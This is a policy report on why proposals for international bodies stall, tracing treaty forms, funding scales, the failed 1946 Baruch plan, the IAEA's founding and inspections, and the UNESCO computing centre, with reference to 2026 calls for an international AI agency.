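# Why proposals for new international bodies stall, and the prospects for an AI agency

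## What an international body is and how one is created

An international body is a standing institution that several governments set up to do a job jointly. Such bodies range from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, to a panel of scientists that writes a report every few years. Governments decide a body's tasks and powers (its mandate) and pay most of its costs.

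During 2026 many political leaders and some heads of AI companies asked for a new body to oversee the most capable AI models. On 21 September leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, and enable verification, meaning checks by inspection or technical means that states or companies keep to agreed rules. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that countries have to set some kind of safeguards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

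Altman had been more specific earlier in the year, when he said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The phrase goes back to OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, which described an authority able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president, said the company would support a body led by the US with China as a member (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In July Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times.

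The governments that matter most for AI were less supportive. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", while the British foreign secretary promised to make the subject central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. China wants to build its own institution, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

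Since the 1940s, sponsors have proposed new international bodies for the environment, health, and science and technology. Several of the best-known proposals ended in refusal, decades of discussion, or something much smaller than the sponsors wanted. This report examines why, and how far the same causes apply to AI.

### Legal forms

According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman's July article named global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for the forum. The three have little in common legally. A UN specialised agency writes the aviation rules. Many of the financial standards come from committees of central bankers and regulators, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose decisions have no legal force. The IAEA has its own treaty and inspectors. Supporting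 "an international body for AI" therefore leaves open most of the choice about what kind of body it should be.

A treaty organisation has its own founding treaty, members, budget and staff. This form can do the most, because states accept legal duties when they join, and those duties can include letting inspectors in. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang describes how IAEA staff use that consent to inspect sites, check plant designs and take environmental samples. Huang also notes that the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude and that members with different interests frequently deadlock. However it is drafted, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

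A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, is a treaty organisation that has made an agreement with the UN but answers to its own members. Under Article 57 of the United Nations Charter these agencies rest on "intergovernmental agreement", so each still needs a treaty or something like it. The link to the UN helps with coordination but doesn't add power over states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that nearly every country has adopted, but a state that departs from one only has to notify ICAO of the difference. The International Telecommunication Union can only make recommendations. The UN website lists the two bodies best known for inspections, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as "related organizations" rather than specialised agencies.

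A UN programme is easier to create because no parliament has to approve it. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, creates it by resolution, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations System* explains. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is an example. A programme can advise, gather data, run projects and host negotiations, but because its creation places no new duties on states, it has no legal power over a government that ignores it. It also relies on voluntary contributions.

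An advisory panel does even less. Its members are experts, appointed by governments or a UN organ, who review the evidence on a subject and publish their findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a well-known example. A panel can make a scientific dispute harder to use as an excuse for inaction, but it cannot set rules or inspect anything. It commits its founders to very little, which may be why governments sometimes settle for one when a stronger proposal stalls.

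Finally, informal groups of states such as the G7 and the G20 have no founding treaty, and their members usually issue declarations. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend binding obligations, and a memorandum of understanding needs no ratification. Such a group can act within months and can leave out a government that would block it. But its agenda tends to change with the chair, and non-member countries have little reason to follow its decisions.

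These forms can combine. Huang's own proposal for AI is a treaty organisation with standing expert committees. States would agree on a general convention first and specific protocols later, so that their duties grow as agreement does. They did this to protect the ozone layer, setting the framework in the 1985 Vienna Convention and adding specific obligations in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

### From proposal to working organisation

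A treaty organisation comes into being through a series of steps, and a proposal can stop at any of them.

A treaty first needs a sponsor. Only states, and international organisations with treaty-making power, can conclude one, so a company's proposal cannot proceed until a government adopts it. Altman wanted the US to lead his proposed forum, but less than three months after his article the White House told the Security Council that it did not want new global structures. The September call has government sponsors, but they asked only that UN members "explore" the idea, so it remains at this step.

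Negotiation comes next. If it succeeds, it ends in adoption, the formal act that fixes the treaty's text. An existing organisation usually adopts a treaty by a resolution of one of its organs. A conference convened for the purpose adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some negotiations, notably on arms, require consensus, so a single determined government can end them. A less visible risk is that negotiators reach consensus by removing the powers that made the body worth proposing.

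Governments then sign the treaty. For most large treaties, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state becomes bound by the treaty itself through ratification. The time between signing and ratification lets a government get approval at home and pass any laws it needs, but it also gives domestic opponents time to organise. The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 and has never ratified it.

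A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states. If any 20 or 30 ratifications are enough, the organisation may open quickly but without the countries whose conduct it was meant to govern. Requiring those countries to ratify lets any one of them block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 listed states and is still not in force. A preparatory commission in Vienna has nonetheless been building up the treaty's verification system, so a body can do real work before its treaty enters into force, though without the full powers its founders planned.

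Even treaties that cause little controversy can take a long time to enter into force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the source of most of the rules just described, entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986 on treaties with international organisations had still not done so when the United Nations issued its guide in 1999.

Once the treaty is in force, the members meet, approve a first budget, agree how much each will pay, choose a head and a host city, and hire staff. An organisation can exist in law and still fail at this point if its members give it too little money to carry out its mandate. UN programmes, panels and informal groups skip signature and ratification, so their creation depends on a sponsor, negotiation and money.

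### Who pays

Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay according to an agreed scale. The Congressional Research Service calls payment a legal obligation that a country accepts on joining. Voluntary contributions are sums that governments or others choose to give, often for a particular purpose. Specialised agencies receive both kinds, while UN programmes rely on voluntary money. An organisation with dues can plan several years ahead and is more independent than one that depends on gifts and has to keep its largest donors interested.

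Most people have the UN's own scale in mind. The General Assembly sets it every three years, broadly by capacity to pay, starting from national income and lowering the share of poorer and heavily indebted countries. No member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget. The percentages below come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027. Suppose a new organisation has an annual budget of $100 million and copies this scale.

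| Member | Share on the UN scale | Dues if all UN members join | Dues if the US and China stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $22.0 million | none |
| China | 20.004% | $20.0 million | none |
| Japan | 6.930% | $6.9 million | $11.9 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $5.7 million | $9.8 million |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $37,000 | $64,000 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | $1,000 | $1,700 |

The US and China together account for 42% of the UN scale. Without them, the other members must divide the same budget, and each one's dues rise by about 72% (leaving aside the special cap for the poorest countries). The increase would be larger for a smaller group. The 20 countries behind the September call account for less than 18% of the scale. If they alone founded the organisation, Germany would owe about $32 million of the $100 million, far above the usual ceiling, so they would have to agree on a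 different scale or a smaller budget.

Such adjustments are routine for treaties that some states have not joined. Albania's share is 0.010% on the UN scale and 0.013% under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), which came to $1,833 for 2025. Some bodies don't use the UN scale. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ties contributions to national income under its own convention and reviews them every three years.

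A legal duty to pay does not guarantee payment. In the same resolution the Assembly urged members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions", which suggests that some do not. Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025) reports that the United States is both the largest contributor and the largest defaulter, and that it once opposed a plan to spread the cost more widely because it feared losing influence. Large contributors seem to value the influence that comes with paying as well as resent the bill, and the founders of a new body have to plan for both.

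### What counts as a stalled proposal

In this report, a stalled proposal is one that had government backing but that governments rejected, left undecided for years, or replaced with a much weaker body. The definition requires government backing because almost anyone can propose an institution. OpenAI's 2023 idea of an inspecting authority does not qualify because no state had yet taken it up, and the September call is too recent to have stalled.

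Rejection is the easiest outcome to recognise, since a government has usually said no on a known date. Delay is harder to recognise because supporters can keep a proposal alive in speeches for decades, and opponents often prefer that to a vote, since nobody has to take the blame for rejecting it. Any cut-off in years would be somewhat arbitrary, so it makes more sense to look at whether negotiations on a text are still progressing. Identifying replacement by a weaker body requires comparing the mandate and legal form the sponsors asked for with the ones they got. A proposed agency with inspectors that ends up as an advisory panel clearly qualifies, while a treaty organisation that opens with a smaller budget than planned is debatable. A weaker body can still be useful, since a modest panel may do good work that a deadlocked agency could not.

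The earlier cases come from three fields. The environmental case is the long campaign for a world environment organisation. The health cases are a proposed council on health threats and a proposed treaty on medical research. The science and technology cases are the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, a computing centre that governments agreed on in 1951, and a biological weapons inspection body that failed in 2001. For contrast, the report also covers two proposals that succeeded, the International Renewable Energy Agency and a scientific panel on chemicals. In each case governments took the idea seriously enough to leave a record of who wanted the body, who resisted it, who would have paid and which existing organisations felt threatened.

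Cases chosen this way cannot give a failure rate, because their outcomes were known before anyone picked them and famous failures attract more historians than quiet ones. Calculating a rate would require a list of every proposal governments ever backed, including those they dropped before drafting a text. The available counts of new and defunct organisations include only bodies that came into existence. The cases can still show at which step a proposal stopped and who stopped it, and the two successes help test explanations for the failures. If the sponsors of the successful proposals also faced a reluctant great power or an older organisation protecting its role, that obstacle alone cannot explain why other proposals failed.

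## Control of atomic energy: the failed 1946 plan and the agency founded in 1957

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, adopted on 24 January 1946, created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting states that kept the rules from states that cheated. Its members were Canada and the eleven countries on the Security Council, including the United States, which had the bomb, and the Soviet Union, which was working hard to build one.

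The American proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Its technical consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report of March 1946 asked governments to give up far more than the UN Charter did. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why officials took such a radical scheme seriously. Many people expected the next war to wipe out whole cities, and the last one had discredited ordinary diplomacy. Governments were already founding new institutions, and the atomic scientists campaigned for international control. Some support was less idealistic, such as that of James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who had taken a hard line until he found that the bomb wasn't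 helping him negotiate with Moscow.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. Much of the work that leads to a power reactor also leads to a bomb, so inspectors watching a national programme would have to guess at the government's intentions. The consultants therefore proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority, rather than governments, own and run all mining, refining and production of the materials that fuel reactors and bombs. A country caught doing any of this itself would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

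The authority would also do research, including on weapons. Governments could keep their own laboratories and power stations, which the authority would license, inspect and supply with "denatured" fuel, supposedly useless for bombs. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that, if the scheme collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, no country would have a decisive head start.

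The scheme had weak points. The consultants wrongly believed that denaturing worked. The United States would have kept making bombs until the authority existed, then handed over its weapons, material and plants in phases, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust it to finish. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee deliberately avoided the questions of enforcement and the Security Council veto.

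### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. Baruch revised it beforehand, apparently partly to avoid looking like a messenger for other people's ideas.

Baruch's best-known change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, possibly including atomic attack, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also put a survey of raw materials first, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secret information before the United States revealed anything comparable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway having given up very little.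 Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies, under licence or inspection, which reduced the authority's role.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance. The veto would still apply, and each state would punish violations under its own laws.

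Washington would not disarm on those terms. It was demobilising its army quickly and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since the plan still needed the Security Council's approval and made little sense without the Soviet Union.

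The talks continued for almost three years after the plan failed. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947 and that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the Americans offered bad terms. Wu faults them for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The fight over the veto supports this view. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, with or without a vote. If so, Baruch spent months on a point of little practical value and gave Moscow an easy reason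 to refuse. The Americans had been more flexible six months earlier. In December 1945 Byrnes went to Moscow with a plan that allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

The other explanation is that no terms could have passed while the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Moscow sped up its programme after Hiroshima, before the United States had proposed a plan, and continued it throughout the talks. Even the less demanding Acheson–Lilienthal version would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign ownership of its uranium mines and to stop its bomb programme while the United States still had a stockpile.

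The historian David Holloway discusses papers from Stalin's personal files, mostly concerning the last three months of 1946, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The introduction to the collection, the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had given up hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

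The evidence favours the second explanation, though it isn't conclusive. "Not necessarily" is a cautious phrase, and Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. In June 1947 the Soviet Union also proposed periodic international inspection of nuclear facilities, though it still rejected international ownership. So a modest inspection agreement may have been worth discussing even under Stalin, but a UN authority that owned Soviet mines almost certainly was not. Better terms probably wouldn't have changed Moscow's refusal, though they would have made it more embarrassing.

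The American monopoly makes the two explanations hard to separate completely. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some researchers who study the episode for lessons about AI conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement US dominance. A different order of steps might have eased that fear, but any plan that froze the position of 1946 would have left the United States knowing how to build a bomb and the Soviet Union still learning.

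Money and rival organisations hardly mattered in this case, though they matter a great deal in some later ones. The negotiators never got far enough to argue over a budget, and no older international organisation had a claim to atomic energy.

### The smaller agency of 1957

By 1953 the American monopoly on the bomb was gone. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Stalin had died in March 1953. Other countries wanted reactors, and the two superpowers now shared an interest, absent in 1946, in keeping the bomb from spreading further.

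On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different kind of agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly. Governments would contribute some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to the agency, which would store it and make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan did not require either superpower to disarm, and Eisenhower pointed out that it could begin before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system, the issue on which the earlier talks had failed.

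The Soviet Union objected at first, and Molotov argued in 1954 that the plan would leave existing weapons untouched while spreading material that could be used to make more. The United States began drafting a statute with friendly governments anyway, and in 1955 the Soviet Union joined the negotiations, perhaps because it wanted influence over the new agency. India resisted inspections, arguing that they would apply to countries that needed help but not to those that already had the bomb. A conference of 81 states nonetheless adopted the IAEA's Statute unanimously in October 1956.

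The Statute needed eighteen ratifications, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*, and these had to include those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Soviet Union ratified in April 1957 and the other four on 29 July, when the Statute entered into force.

The new agency's mandate was far smaller than the one in the 1946 plan. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists the agency's main functions as promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy, applying safeguards (checks against military use) to projects it assists, and applying them elsewhere when a member asks. The agency owned no mines, had no say over the superpowers' weapons, and couldn't punish violators. Its Board of Governors reports any violation it finds to the Security Council, where the permanent members have kept their vetoes, much as Gromyko had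 wanted.

The 1946 plan asked governments to give things up, whereas the 1957 agency promised them reactors, training and fuel in return for accepting some checks. The fuel bank at the centre of Eisenhower's speech never amounted to much, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers, but civilian help was still enough to make membership attractive. Western Europe soon had a second inspectorate, because the founders of the European Community set up Euratom with its own inspectors. The two organisations later had to negotiate how to divide the work there.

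The agency's success does not settle the argument about the 1946 plan, because both the terms and the balance of weapons had changed by 1957. But having the bomb was not enough to make the Soviet Union cooperate. The talks lapsed soon after its 1949 test, and its first response to Eisenhower's proposal was also unfavourable.

### How IAEA inspection works

IAEA inspection resembles a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and sends design information about those facilities to the agency. Facility operators keep records of everything that enters, leaves or changes form, and the state reports the changes. Inspectors then visit, compare the records with the reports, count and weigh items, and take measurements and samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

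The central calculation is a material balance, which the agency draws up for each area of a plant over a set period:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether measurement error can explain the difference. The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

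Accounting for nuclear material works well for countable items, such as fuel rods, and less well for plants that process large amounts of liquid or powder. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants also have to rely on cameras, continuous monitoring and a near-constant presence. So Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants had some reason to doubt that inspection could be enough.

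### How the agency's powers grew

In its first decade the IAEA inspected only particular facilities and materials, usually because a supplier had made inspection a condition of a sale. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, states that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers had no such duty, and they place only the civilian facilities they choose under inspection. The IAEA's largest task thus came from a separate treaty, eleven years after its founding, when governments already had an organisation that could do the job.

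The new system still depended on what states declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the nuclear material it had declared there, but they did not look for undeclared activity. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much stronger powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at the same site.

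The agency responded by using more satellite images and intelligence from member states, and by testing dust for traces of nuclear work. In 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors into more places at short notice, including some where it has declared no nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary; Iran, for example, signed it in 2003 but never ratified it.

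### Members, money and Iran

The IAEA had 181 member states in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, and Timor-Leste became the 182nd in September 2026. About 350 of its roughly 2,500 employees are inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

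Members fund the IAEA's regular budget through assessed contributions. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets it at €442.1 million for 2026, the same as in 2025, including €171.4 million for verification. Technical cooperation and work that needs voluntary money bring the total to €759 million, but about a quarter of that had no funding when the agency drew up the plan. After inflation, the flat budget amounts to a cut of 3.8% a year. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, noted that the draft for 2027 repeated the cut.

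Members also pay late. In June 2026 the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Some of the largest contributors were in arrears.

Iran is the agency's most serious current problem. Inspectors have not been inside the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran's stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which the agency would normally check every month. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material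 at those sites. The agency has had no closing stock to measure for a year and a half.

Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. Stalin's government had a similar worry about Baruch's survey, because information given to inspectors can help an enemy choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject Iran's position and told the Board on 19 November that no technical reason prevents access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

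Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. It told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

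## Computing: the international centre agreed in 1951 and closed in 1988

While the atomic talks were failing, governments were discussing an international laboratory for a much less contentious technology, the electronic computer. In May 1946 the French delegation proposed one to the commission preparing UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the United States drew up its own proposal the same year. The idea returned in 1948, when the UN Economic and Social Council set up a committee on possible UN research laboratories. This history is less well known than the Baruch plan, partly because most of the resulting organisation's files lay forgotten in a UNESCO cellar until 2010. Pohle (2016) used them to reconstruct much of it in *Information for All*.

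The case for sharing a computer depended on computers being scarce. They filled whole rooms, and scientists used them for calculations too long to do by hand. *UNESCO and Informatics* (Passman, 2005), a memoir by a former UNESCO science director, says that around 1950 informed people thought the world might need only a handful of computers. If they had been right, one shared machine would have saved most countries from buying their own.

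### Choosing a host

A UN committee under the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley favoured the Mathematisch Centrum in Amsterdam as the site, but UNESCO asked for bids in November 1949. Denmark and institutes in Rome, Amsterdam and Zurich applied, all hoping the centre would bring money for their own computing work. Denmark soon dropped out to work with Sweden, and Switzerland withdrew in the autumn of 1951 after the terms had worsened. According to Bruderer's *In Pursuit of an International Computation Center in Europe*, the ostensible Swiss reason was that the technical university in Zurich had rented a German computer, the Z4, and had learned enough to build its own. Bruderer thinks the Swiss government probably also wanted to improve its chances of hosting CERN, which went to Geneva.

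Herman Goldstine, a colleague of the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton, then wrote a new proposal for only a computing service, without a research laboratory. Goldstine had first preferred Switzerland and doubted that the Rome institute knew enough about modern electronic computers, but he recommended Rome. A conference in Paris agreed, and on 6 December 1951 eight governments signed a convention to create the International Computation Centre.

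The convention was more ambitious than Goldstine's plan. It gave equal weight to research, training, and a computing and advisory service, and it required the centre to put its members' needs first, especially those of members with limited resources. But it left the decision to open any laboratory to a later assembly of the members.

### Ten years to find ten ratifications

The convention would enter into force once ten states had joined. Belgium, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico and Turkey signed first, and Liberia and the Netherlands signed within the next five weeks, according to Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Internationaal Rekencentrum* (1952), the Dutch government's printed copy of the treaty. The United States, Britain and France had not signed. All ten signatories still had to ratify or accept the convention at home, so if one dropped out, the convention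 could not take effect unless another country joined.

Members owed modest dues of $2,000 to $20,000 a year, depending on their share of UNESCO's budget, and could use the centre's services free up to a limit that the assembly would set. Ten members in the lowest band would have raised only $20,000 a year, so the centre needed some larger countries to have a useful budget.

Britain had helped to write the plan, and its delegate welcomed it at the UN in August 1951. But the UN Economic and Social Council's *Official Records, Thirteenth Session, 517th Meeting* (1951) show that the delegate also predicted that Britain would get little direct benefit for some time and that the centre would in practice serve a region. Pohle similarly writes that Britain and the United States stayed out because they were developing national computing centres and saw no advantage in an international one. Many poorer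 countries either did not yet see what computers could do for them or could not afford the dues, which came on top of what they already paid UNESCO. The dues were extra because UNESCO, which coordinated research in other sciences through its own secretariat, had put computing into a separate organisation that states had to join.

Records of which countries ratified the 1951 agreement, and when, are patchy. Japan ratified it in June 1952. In January 1957 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed ratification by Italy and Belgium, and urged other European governments to ratify "forthwith" and help pay for a temporary centre (*International Computation Centre*, 1957). That September UNESCO set up a provisional centre in Rome with the Italian Institute of Higher Mathematics.

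The convention entered into force on 28 November 1961, eight days short of ten years after the first signatures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the establishment of the International Computation Centre* (1951) and the *Convention for the Establishment of the International Computation Center* (1951) in Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic documents, both give this date. The Dutch database shows no entry into force for the Netherlands, which Shapley's committee had preferred as host, so the country seems never to have joined.

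By then computers were no longer rare. The Rome institute had expected generous funding, and when it did not come, Italy's national research council bought a computer from the Manchester company Ferranti. It was running by December 1955 and stayed in use until 1967. The host country therefore had its own machine six years before the centre legally existed, and had bought it from Britain, which did not join the centre. At about the time UNESCO set up the provisional centre, it observed that many countries were founding computing institutes and that large research laboratories were adding computing divisions. Computer specialists also found a way to cooperate without a treaty. A UNESCO congress in Paris in 1959 led to the International Federation for Information Processing, an association of national societies that still exists.

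It is hard to say how much the delay itself harmed the centre. Bruderer blames the late opening on a lack of money. A centre with a working computer in 1953 would probably have been useful for a few years, since Italy's purchase shows there was demand. But once richer countries could buy their own machines, it would have had little to offer them. UNESCO also helped to found CERN at about the same time, and CERN's convention, signed in 1953, entered into force the next year. The most likely reason for the difference is that few European countries could have paid for a large particle accelerator alone, and accelerators did not become ordinary purchases as computers did.

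The centre also had no real opponent. Britain approved of it in principle, and France, Pakistan and Iran spoke in favour. But governments that expected little from it did not join. The low threshold of any ten states did not solve this, because the countries with the most computing experience had the least need to join, and without them the centre had less to offer everyone else.

The historian David Nofre argues that, before the centre opened, the project helped to spread computer technology in the four countries that had bid to host it. Bruderer disagrees about Switzerland, where the project significantly delayed the computer that the Zurich university was planning to build.

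### A new name and new members

The centre opened in January 1962 and became operational in 1964. It had few members, and UNESCO, which had a permanent seat on its governing bodies, was unwilling to fund it. The budget was too small to carry out the programme, and without a proper programme the centre could not attract new members. France and Spain joined but left because it had achieved so little.

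A reorganisation between 1969 and 1974 gave the centre a different job. By its own account, it formally became the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) in December 1974 (Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, 1985). "Informatics", which the French scientist Philippe Dreyfus coined from "information" and "automatic", covers how people and societies use computers as well as the machines themselves. The new work did not depend on owning a rare computer. The bureau advised governments on computer policy, sent technical missions, ran training seminars and paid for pilot projects. It also held two world conferences in Rome on data that crosses borders.

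France and Spain rejoined in 1973, but most members were developing countries, which China's World AI Cooperation Organization also emphasises. IBI held that governments must control the computerisation of their countries, and that developing countries needed "a supranational institution such as IBI" in which to work out their policies. This doctrine served IBI's own interests, though no other international organisation was then working on computing in developing countries.

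The best-known result was a conference on computer policy that IBI and UNESCO held in Torremolinos, Spain, in September 1978, with 300 representatives from 78 countries. Pohle finds its 44 recommendations superficial compared with the research behind them. Passman, the conference's secretary-general, thinks it played an important role in adapting computers to the needs of dozens of countries. As an organiser, he may be generous, but IBI's membership rose to more than 40 afterwards, so many governments evidently thought it worth joining.

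France, Italy and Spain were the only industrialised members, and they paid nearly 90% of the budget. Japan and Belgium, which had ratified in the 1950s, had presumably left. The scale of dues in the 1951 convention could not have given the three remaining countries so large a share, because forty members at the lowest rate would have owed $80,000 in total and three at the highest rate $60,000. Either IBI had changed the scale, the three were giving extra, or many of the others were not paying.

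IBI survived for years without the United States or Britain, though with a narrow base of support. It could help developing countries buy and use computers sensibly, but it had much less influence over the companies that made them, most of which were American.

### The dispute with UNESCO and the closure

Preparing the 1978 conference together brought IBI and UNESCO into conflict. IBI considered itself the only organisation competent in informatics, and accepted UNESCO's expertise only in education and scientific coordination. UNESCO thought itself better prepared to cover the whole subject. Each claimed to have led the regional meetings before the conference. Their mandates clearly overlapped, and UNESCO had helped to create the overlap by putting computing into a separate organisation in 1951.

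Soon afterwards IBI's Argentine director-general, Fermín Bernasconi, began planning a second conference as a step towards a "New International Informatics Order". The phrase echoed a campaign by developing countries at UNESCO for a fairer balance in world news and media, which the United States strongly opposed. Bernasconi wanted IBI to lead developing countries against Western dominance of the computer industry. Many governments disliked depending on a few, mostly American, companies, but they did not think computing needed an order of its own. IBI hoped the declaration from its 1981 meeting in Mexico would grow into a global charter, but only 12 countries signed it.

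The United States already refused to work with IBI except through UNESCO. It was also attacking UNESCO over the media campaign, and UNESCO did not want a second quarrel of the same kind. In 1983 IBI launched a more conciliatory programme, meant to match developing countries' needs with what industrialised countries could supply, but this did not win over IBI's critics.

That year UNESCO's General Conference dropped the plan for a second joint conference and decided to strengthen UNESCO's own work on computing. In 1984 a committee began to prepare an Intergovernmental Informatics Programme, which started in 1986. UNESCO's regular budget covered the programme, so governments could take part without paying extra dues. UNESCO expected governments to be tempted to leave IBI for the new programme, according to Pohle, who cites a confidential memo from January 1984.

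The 1951 convention let any member leave on a year's notice after its first three years. France gave notice in 1984, the same year that a French scientist, André Danzin, became chair of the committee preparing UNESCO's programme, and Pohle does not think this was a coincidence. Spain followed, and so did Italy, which had been the host country from the start. Saving money cannot have been the whole reason, because Spain and Italy gave large sums to the UNESCO programme. To replace the three countries' share, the remaining members would have had to pay almost ten times as much, and some were already failing to pay.

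In 1987 the members decided to dissolve IBI. It closed in April 1988 with 108 employees and debts of $20 million. Passman, a former UNESCO official, writes that it had "run out of momentum". That understates what happened, since UNESCO had set up the alternative that IBI's main funders chose. The bureau's politics had made that choice easier, but three countries paid nearly all its costs, so it would have been in trouble whenever they lost interest.

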